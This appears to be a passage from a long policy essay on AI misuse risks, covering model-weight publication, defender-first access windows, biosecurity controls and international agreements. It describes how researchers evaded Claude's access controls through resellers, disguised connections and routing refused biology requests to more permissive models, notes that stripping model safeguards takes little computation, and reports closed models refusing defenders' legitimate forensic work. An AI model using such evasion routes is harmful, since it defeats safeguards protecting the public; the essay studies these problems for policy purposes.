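The agencies admit that none of this is new. The last item is probably the most useful against an unknown flaw, because a company with tested backups can recover from an attack it failed to prevent. But the call came with no funding or deadlines, and four months later tens of millions of PHP installations were still vulnerable. Uren agrees with the call's direction and wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, though he calls this "a heavy lift".

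### Whom withholding a model delays

Glasswing relied on keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers, but that also kept it away from most defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out which side loses more time. Each group will eventually get a substitute, meaning another AI model good enough for the same job. It might build, steal or distil one, or download a rival's.

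Suppose a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λt)

Publishing the withheld model at the start would have helped the group only if it still had no substitute, so this also measures how much publication adds at that date.

In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year, an average wait of about 13 months, and ordinary defenders at a rate of 0.70, about 17 months. After one year, the chance of still having no substitute is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so publication would add more to the defenders' abilities. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication would instead add nearly four times as much to the attackers' abilities as to the defenders'. In general, withholding favours whichever group finds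 substitutes faster.

Whether to publish a model also depends on whether attackers could get a substitute. Casual attackers have almost no way to get one, so publication gives them nearly the whole benefit of the model. A hostile intelligence service does have ways to get one, and if it already has an equivalent, withholding the model deprives defenders without hindering the service.

Commey compares the total benefits and harms of four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, giving selected defenders access before publishing in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges assumed for the inputs and are not the chances that each policy is right. Keeping the model closed came out best in 32.3% of the combinations when Commey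 widened the ranges, but in only 7.7% with narrower ranges.

### The chance that a defender-first window works

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders can use a model before everyone else. It succeeds if they finish putting protection in place before the window closes or attackers find a substitute for the model.

Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance density for defenders finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have nothing is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end gives the chance of success:

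μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Over a one-year window, with μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the chance is 0.725 × 0.968, or about 70%. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, it is 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11%.

| | Quick defenders, slow attackers | Slow defenders, quick attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' average time to deploy | 5 months | 2 years |
| Attackers' average time to a substitute | 13 months | 3 months |
| Chance of success in one year | 70% | 11% |
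| Chance of success with no time limit | 72% | 11% |

Extending the window beyond a year hardly helps in either case, because one side has usually won the race by then. Speeding up defenders' work helps much more.

Real windows may be shorter than a year whatever the developer plans. Glasswing's members had about four months before GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. With the faster defenders and slower attackers, a four-month window succeeds about 50% of the time. If those defenders took two years on average instead of five months, the figure would be 13%. (This counts rival releases twice, since λ already includes them, so the true chances would be somewhat higher.)

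The formula follows from its assumptions, but the 70% and the 11% depend on rates that Commey chose as illustrations. Nobody has measured how long skilled attackers or typical defenders take to get a substitute, or how long it takes to turn access into working protection. UK AISI's capability lag compares release dates, not when a particular gang gets a model running, so it does not measure λ.

The assumptions also tend to overstate the window's benefit. The formula follows a single typical deployment and leaves out faulty patches and the possibility that a selected company leaks the model. It treats each side's progress as independent, though GLM-5.3's publication gave attackers and defenders a substitute on the same day. A partner that repairs its own products may do nothing for a hospital that uses another company's. Commey recommends ending a window when patches have been tested and systems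 protected, instead of on a set date. That would suit a developer who controls the only such model, but a rival can still publish one before the patches are ready.

### When safeguards block defenders

Hugging Face's investigation of its July break-in is still the clearest case of restrictions getting in a defender's way. Closed models refused to analyze the company's record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents because it contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a released model, on its own servers. The model helped identify which passwords and keys the agents had reached, and the evidence never left the company.

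Commey cautions that nobody ran a matched comparison and that the number of other defenders who meet such refusals is unknown. Hugging Face could buy access to the closed models, but their filters were the obstacle, so the case is stronger evidence against indiscriminate filters than against keeping weights private.

In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for verified security professionals, with fewer blocks on hacking requests, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Hugging Face advised keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model ready on local servers. An older released model may be good enough for that purpose, as GLM-5.2 was.

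### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should expect dangerous abilities to spread. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes cheap and common. One way to use the buffer is a defender-first window, which gives defenders access to a model before others get it. Governments can also use the buffer without special access, for instance by paying to replace hospitals' old computer systems.

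A buffer helps defenders only if it lasts longer than the work they need to do. For hacking, it has recently been about four to seven months, which is long enough to patch a browser several times, but replacing a water company's control system can take years. Work that slow has to start before the dangerous model exists, and it is worth starting now because attackers already exploit the same weaknesses.

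Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe what such preparation might include in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. Some measures avoid the harmful use, as when the police arrest a gang before it attacks. Others defend against it, so that the attack fails. The rest remedy the damage afterwards, for example by restoring a hospital's records from backups.

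The framework is useful because it helps defenders consider measures other than patching. If a power company can't safely update a controller this year, it can disconnect the controller from the internet and practise running the plant by hand. The company can take both steps without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

### Does wide access favour defenders?

Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who is now an investor, goes further than the signatories of July's letter on open weights and says AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. This could be true in the long run, because defenders can search their own code before they release it, and one patch can protect millions of users. Anthropic also expects software to become much safer eventually, but thinks the period when people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly is dangerous.

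Patching currently lags behind attack. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, says that AI "is not quite as good at creating patches for bugs" as it is at exploiting them. Even a perfect patch has to be installed, and a better model would not solve that problem for a power station that can't restart its control system whenever a supplier publishes an update, or for a small council that may have nobody to install it.

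Rushing out patches carries its own risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the American air traffic network, where a fault grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Many people suspected rushed patching. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov of A Security said companies were installing emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing.

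The evidence that hurried patching caused individual outages is much weaker. The government and the companies said they had found no link between the failures and no sign of a cyberattack. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patching after the PHP alert, while the NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. So hurried patching probably caused one outage and may have contributed to others.

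Wide access to models seems to help software makers and well-staffed security teams first, and to leave systems that are neglected or slow to be updated more exposed for some years. Most organisations don't need to find flaws themselves, but they need their suppliers to find them and must then install the fixes without breaking anything. This is a reason to give the strongest models to suppliers early, including the volunteers who maintain software like PHP. Limiting access to a short list of large partners will miss many of those volunteers, while releasing a model makes it available to both the volunteers and attackers.

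Organisations can also reduce the rush by treating only some patches as urgent. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers and companies disclosed in 2026, attackers had used only 1,363, according to Josh Bressers of VulnCheck. A bank could install patches for those within hours and test the others properly before installing them. The approach will work less well if AI lets attackers exploit a larger share of the flaws. Some dangerous flaws may also seem harmless at first, as PHP2Shell did for two years.

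## Blocking biological attacks outside the model

A software patch can protect millions of web servers within days, but nobody can protect people from a new virus that quickly. However, while a hacker may need little more than a model and a server to run it on, someone planning a biological attack must also get materials, equipment and laboratory skill from elsewhere, even with a model's instructions.

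Aum Shinrikyo had tens of millions of dollars and trained scientists but still failed to make biological weapons. Governments can control some of the physical inputs to such weapons without knowing which model an attacker has, or whether the attacker used one at all. These controls therefore still work after a model is released, whereas filtering dangerous text out of training data helps only with future models.

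### How much models help beginners

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI tested deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss, which were at most slightly better in biology than models already released.

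A model's high test score doesn't show that a beginner could do the work with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Massachusetts laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus, using a virus not known to cause disease. All of them could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

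| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of those tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

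The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, who would have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory. The result is good evidence that laboratory work was a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025, though it does little to show that AI gave them no help.

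Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Wrong advice was therefore an obstacle alongside the participants' lack of manual skill. This makes the trial less reassuring, because a later model can give better advice even if it can't improve anyone's manual skill.

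Newer models have since surpassed every model in the trial. The participants mostly used models from the generation of Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Anthropic, for example, has since launched Opus 5 and Fable 5. Among released models, K3 and GLM-5.3 have overtaken gpt-oss in general ability, so OpenAI's 2025 tests are also a poor guide to what downloadable models can do now.

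AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did programming tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Comparing the two studies suggests that the knowledge barrier has fallen further than the practical one, though the group of ten is very small.

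### Professional scientists and the accounts Anthropic banned

Working scientists already have the practical skill that beginners lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of its September disclosure, describes five cases of researchers who used Claude for work on viruses or toxins. The researchers got access through resellers, disguised connections or accounts in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

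In each case the research could have led to a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The disclosure is evidence that scientists in such places want American models and will hide to get them, but it is not evidence that any of them was building a weapon.

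Banning the accounts had limited success. One of the banned services supplied AI to dozens of life scientists, and its operator returned within days under new identities. The operator had also set up the service to send biology requests to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic doesn't say whether those were released models, but a released model on private servers would serve the same purpose.

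Anthropic's filters pushed one researcher on to older models, which mostly helped with data analysis, planning and writing. But the filters let most of the toxin research through, because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts working on new compounds. Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

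### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy custom-made DNA from specialist suppliers. This makes the suppliers a chokepoint, and many of the large ones already check their orders voluntarily. An order goes through four steps:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
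3. If the software finds a match or the customer seems suspicious, the supplier investigates, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.
4. The supplier reports any concern it can't resolve to the authorities and keeps a record.

The last step, reporting the customer, matters because someone turned away by one company can try another. A report lets the police look for that person elsewhere.

Screening software needs regular updates. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers tested the software on proteins that AI had redesigned to look different from known dangerous ones. Some of the designs got past it, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, and screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared. Before the fixes, detection rates varied widely between programs. Afterwards, the programs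 caught an average of about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to keep their function. The researchers tested only the software and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The fixes were quick because the researchers warned the companies before publishing, which a hostile group would not do.

### Who has to screen

American rules on nucleic acid screening have changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes voluntary guidance in 2010, a requirement under the Biden administration for anyone receiving federal research money, and an order in mid-2025 that reversed that requirement. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

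Federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software instead of accepting companies' assurances. The software's operators will report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. New benchtop machines will have to block any job that approved software has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Anyone who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole university.

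This policy is strong for the people it covers, but most of them are not the people a government should worry about. A private company or individual that takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports two further criticisms. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work, though he calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

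Support for going further is unusually wide. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA suppliers, signed an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with companies that save money by skipping the checks. A Senate bill introduced in January would make all gene suppliers screen orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

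Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding screening rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34% and argues for asking Beijing to adopt screening as well. It warns that a single supplier with weak checks can give everyone a way around screening.

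A large market can influence suppliers abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that if foreign companies had to screen in order to sell to Americans, many would make screening their general practice. That seems likely for exporters, but the requirement would not affect a supplier that sells only in its own country, or a government that makes its own DNA. Screening is therefore best suited to stopping individuals and small groups, whom threats are also least likely to deter.

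### Finding an outbreak and slowing it down

If an attacker gets past these controls, the next task is to detect the outbreak. Hospitals can test patients with unexplained illnesses, and laboratories can look for viruses in sewage, which may reveal an infection before many people see a doctor. If cases double every five days, finding the outbreak 15 days, or three doublings, earlier means finding it with one-eighth as many cases. This benefit is lost if officials take those 15 days to agree on what the result means.

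Masks and clean air can help before anyone has identified the virus. Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, work against most airborne germs. Governments can stockpile them, as many wished they had in early 2020. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or disable germs in indoor air. The amount of virus that builds up in a room is roughly inversely proportional to how often clean air replaces the room's air, so going from two air changes an hour to six cuts it by about two-thirds. Cleaning the air does much less to protect two people talking face to face, and nothing against a disease that mosquitoes carry.

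An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that the number is three without any protection, that respirators prevent half of infections, and that cleaner air prevents 40% of the rest. The number falls to

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

and the outbreak slowly dies out without a vaccine. These percentages are invented and would be hard to reach, partly because people infect their families at home, where few would wear a respirator. But a smaller reduction would still slow the spread and give vaccine makers more time.

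The times below are rough estimates, based mainly on the experience of covid-19.

| Defence | Time needed once an outbreak starts | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Testing patients and sewage | Days to weeks | Sampling sites, laboratories and trained staff |
| Respirators | Days from a stockpile, months from new factories | The stockpile |
| Air cleaning | Weeks for portable filters, years for rebuilding ventilation | Equipment already installed in busy buildings |
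| Vaccines | About 11 months to the first approval of a fully tested covid-19 vaccine in the West | Research on related viruses and spare factory capacity |

### Is attack faster than defence?

In his July statement on open weights, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei worried that a capable enough model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. He wrote that defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case" and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day favours the attackers, because the defenders still have to run trials, build factories and vaccinate billions of people.

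The Covid-19 vaccine record partly supports him. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, volunteers received the first test doses of one vaccine in March, and Britain approved another in early December, much sooner than "multi-year" suggests. But a year after the British approval, more than 40% of the world's population had not had a first dose. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a threat. Even if they achieve it, manufacturing and delivery will take longer.

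His critics can point out that the attack may not be quick either. Only four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, and those tasks left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. This result is the best evidence against an immediate surge in amateur attacks. It is much weaker evidence about trained scientists, and models have improved a good deal since the trial.

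AI can also speed up the defence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that this deserves at least as much attention as the threat. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. Savings like this could help vaccine makers, but designing the covid-19 vaccines was already quick, and AI can do little to shorten the months it takes to see whether volunteers stay healthy.

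Supporters of open weights can rightly add that safeguards on closed models get in the way of legitimate biologists. Fable 5 restricts many kinds of research question that have both peaceful and harmful uses, so a small vaccine laboratory might turn to a released model, much as Hugging Face did after its break-in. But the argument for wide access is weaker in biology than in hacking, because access programmes for verified researchers could remove most of these obstacles, and there are far fewer vaccine laboratories than organisations that need to defend their computers.

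The most convincing reply to Amodei is that defenders can prepare before an attack. A government can buy respirators, improve the air in schools and hospitals, and set up sewage testing years in advance, without knowing which virus will come. Those measures also help against natural epidemics, which is why Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation alongside screening. In June, Anthropic (2026) also called for investment in resilience to biological attacks. It is hard to get governments to pay for equipment that may sit unused for a decade, and they need to do so before released models can guide a beginner through the laboratory work.

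## International agreements and the actors outside them

A government can stockpile respirators on its own, but it needs an international agreement to stop companies in other countries from publishing more capable models. Such an agreement restrains only those who join and comply with it.

### Why one outsider is enough

Suppose ten developers in several countries could each train a model that guides a beginner through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Nine agree not to publish the weights, but the tenth publishes, and anyone who wants such a model can now get one. If the first of the nine would otherwise have published in January and the tenth published in July, the agreement delayed the release by six months.

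One developer can supply the whole world with an AI model at almost no cost, because a file can be copied without limit. With most goods, every supplier that refuses to sell leaves the buyer with less. If nine of ten uranium suppliers refuse to sell to a country, the tenth can sell only what it has, probably at a higher price.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1983, imagined a low island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to international cooperation, using smallpox eradication as an example. The virus could spread again from any country that still had it, so success depended on the last country to eliminate it, which was Somalia in 1977.

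Eradicating smallpox was easier in one respect, because no country gained anything by keeping the disease. A developer can gain a lot by publishing when its rivals have stopped, since it then has the best free model in the world and the users and prestige that come with it. The incentive to stay outside such an agreement therefore grows as the agreement becomes more effective.

Even fairly reliable developers can add up to an unreliable group. If each of the ten holds back with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is

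r^10

That is about 60% when r is 0.95, and 90% when r is 0.99. In practice the decisions are linked, because a government can restrain every developer on its territory at once, so the number of governments matters more than the number of companies. Nearly all leading developers are American or Chinese.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives rough estimates of the delay. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The first estimate is close to the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI measured in hacking. The second could be too short, because a developer that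 relied on weights published by others would slow down once those others stopped publishing.

### Four ways of dealing with outsiders

Governments have dealt for decades with countries that refuse to join agreements, mostly agreements on nuclear weapons. They have formed groups of suppliers, required every state to police its own residents, intercepted shipments, and restricted trade with countries that haven't joined.

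India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They keep a common list of sensitive equipment and generally sell those items only to countries that accept inspections. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree not to make the same sale without consulting it.

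A supplier group's great strength is that it doesn't need the outsider's consent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has made nuclear programmes slower and more expensive but has not stopped them all. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from his workplace in the Netherlands, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008, under American pressure, the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Suppliers are tempted to relax the rules for an outsider whose friendship or business they value.

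This method suits products with few suppliers, such as AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes a machine essential to producing them. A supplier group for weights would have to include every developer willing to publish, so it would face the ten-developer problem. Khan's designs resemble weights more closely than uranium does, since a single theft spread them to four countries. But those countries still needed years to build centrifuges, whereas someone with K3's weights needs only a server.

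A government that won't accept limits on itself may still be willing to restrain its residents. In April 2004, two months after Khan confessed on television, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540. It obliges every state, whatever treaties it has signed, to outlaw private attempts to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control the related materials. More than 180 countries have reported on their laws, but many still lack some of the laws the resolution requires, and the committee that reads the reports can't punish anyone.

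Resolution 1540 already applies to a terrorist who makes a biological weapon with K3's help, because the weapon is illegal however the terrorist made it. A similar resolution could require every country to make model hosts check their customers, or make DNA suppliers screen their orders. That would close some of the gaps that criminals now exploit by going abroad. It would do little to stop hackers who work for a government, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it.

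In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it go because no law allowed anyone to keep the cargo. Five months later the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to improve interdiction, which means stopping shipments on their way. Members agree to search suspicious ships and aircraft within their jurisdiction and to make it easier for others to do so. More than 100 countries have endorsed the initiative, but China has not. In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Khan's network to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, though it was already negotiating before the ship was diverted.

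A navy could stop a ship loaded with AI servers in the same way. Finding one server among thousands of containers is much harder, and people can download K3 without shipping anything.

The most successful treaty of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It limits chemicals such as CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and bans trade in them between parties and non-parties. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and, later, buyers for products that contained the chemicals. The parties also paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit, because staying out costs more as more countries join.

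Robert Trager, who co-wrote the study of deterring terrorists, and other researchers proposed something similar for AI in 2023. An international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Members would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to import goods made using those countries' AI. The import ban would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether AI helped design a chair, for example. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided it wasn't feasible.

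Trade penalties could influence a company that wants foreign customers, as most developers do. They would have less effect on countries that only use released models, since those countries would still get the models free. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, countries outside the agreement lost access to the chemicals themselves.

Violations also come to light differently. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then cracked down. The ozone layer could recover from a few years of cheating. A violation of an agreement against publishing weights would be easy to detect, because the weights would be public, but by then it would be too late to contain that model.

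### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 international inspectors found that it had misreported its plutonium. When they demanded a special inspection, based partly on intelligence from other countries, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended the decision after talks with the United States, left in January 2003, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions were not enough to make North Korea stop.

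Each of the four methods had a weakness in North Korea's case. Suppliers could withhold equipment, but North Korea had its own uranium and a working reactor, and it got centrifuge technology from Khan. Resolution 1540 addresses non-state actors, not a state's own weapons programme. Ships have kept transferring banned cargo to each other at sea. Sanctions depended mainly on China, which handles most of North Korea's trade and does not want its neighbour to collapse. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

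The NPT survived all this and is still useful. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. A treaty can still work with four outsiders if each arms only itself, or helps one or two others with great difficulty. But an agreement on model releases would have very little left to protect if four outsiders published their weights.

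Withdrawal is another weakness. The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice, and a country can build up technology as a member before leaving. An AI agreement would need to handle this better, particularly if it rewarded members with chips.

### The MIRI draft and its terms for non-parties

Most proposals for AI treaties contain little about countries that refuse to sign, but the MIRI draft is an exception. Its main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, not crime or terrorism, though Scher and colleagues expect it to reduce misuse too. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, restricts research into better AI methods, and tracks AI chips.

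Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^24 calculations. They would have to report training runs above 10^22 calculations and get approval for them. They would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspectors. In return, they could make and own chips and run existing models. The table compares the main terms.

| Activity | Party | Non-party |
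|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Normally approved | Normally refused |
| Buying machines that make AI chips | Needs American and Chinese consent | Normally refused |
| Renting chips located in a member country | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Owning more than 16 H100s' worth of chips | Allowed in declared facilities | Not allowed |
| Training above 10^24 calculations | Banned | Possible grounds for sanctions, sabotage or force |

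Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members any processor made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including those in ordinary phones and laptops. This is the draft's equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, and it could be much more painful. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI services.

If denial fails, Article XII allows "protective actions" against anyone, member or not, when there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. A government should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. It could then sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or destroy them by force. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the action to change a regime or take territory. Other members would promise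 not to retaliate.

A member wanting to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and most important chip-making equipment under supervision. This clause directly addresses what North Korea did, but a government that has decided to race for superintelligence is unlikely to dismantle its data centres first. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as remote switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

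The draft accepts that nobody can prevent people from using models whose weights are already public. It would ban training an older model further with more than 10^23 calculations, to limit how much anyone could improve it. This limit is generous for someone who wants to misuse a model. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take about ten weeks to reach it, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation.

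The limit on chip clusters might affect criminals more, although it has another purpose. It covers memory as well as speed, with a maximum of 1,280 gigabytes. K3 takes up about 1,560 gigabytes, so a gang with a private K3 server would have to keep it in a declared facility or break the law. Inspectors would mainly check that nobody was using the server for training, but the gang would probably want to avoid any inspection. But smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b would fit on a single unmonitored chip.

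The draft would stop the release of more capable models by stopping anyone from training them. Training the largest Chinese model as of October 2026 took about 20 times as many calculations as the limit allows. Some people will see the limit as the only reliable solution to the weakest-link problem. But it would also rule out better closed models, so anyone worried only about hackers and terrorists would be giving up a great deal to control publication.

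### Objections to the draft

The Executive Council, which would run the agreement, would start with two members, the United States and China. It could add others and would consult them, but each founder would have a veto, and the Council could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Other countries might accept this out of fear or because they wanted chips. They would have good reason to resent it, as many already resent the NPT's division between countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. In July 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said of AI that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

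The Council would also judge whether a protective action was justified. Its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against itself. A smaller member that misused Article XII could not block a ruling against it.

The draft's legal justification for force also has a problem. It relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. The draft treats all unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company in a non-member country could become a target of force if it trained a programming model above those limits.

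Escalation is the most serious objection. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a non-member that is bombed could strike back, and it may have nuclear weapons, as Russia and India do. Scher and colleagues answer that spelling out the rules makes the threat clearer and harder to abuse, and that leaders who understood the danger of extinction would accept the risk of escalation. They estimate that many experts put the danger of extinction at around 10%. Their argument depends heavily on such estimates, and it would not justify bombing a data centre to prevent a lesser harm such as better ransomware.

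Verification would get harder as the chips became fewer. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued despite the ban on research, a model that needs 10^24 calculations today would need

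10^24 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22

after four years. Sixteen H100s could do that in about nine days, without any inspector knowing.

The agreement therefore also depends on stopping the research, which is harder to monitor than chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing power, an amount Scher considers effectively undetectable. Scher lists 28 possible checks, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists and sting operations. Criminalizing the research might cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though Scher calls this figure speculative.

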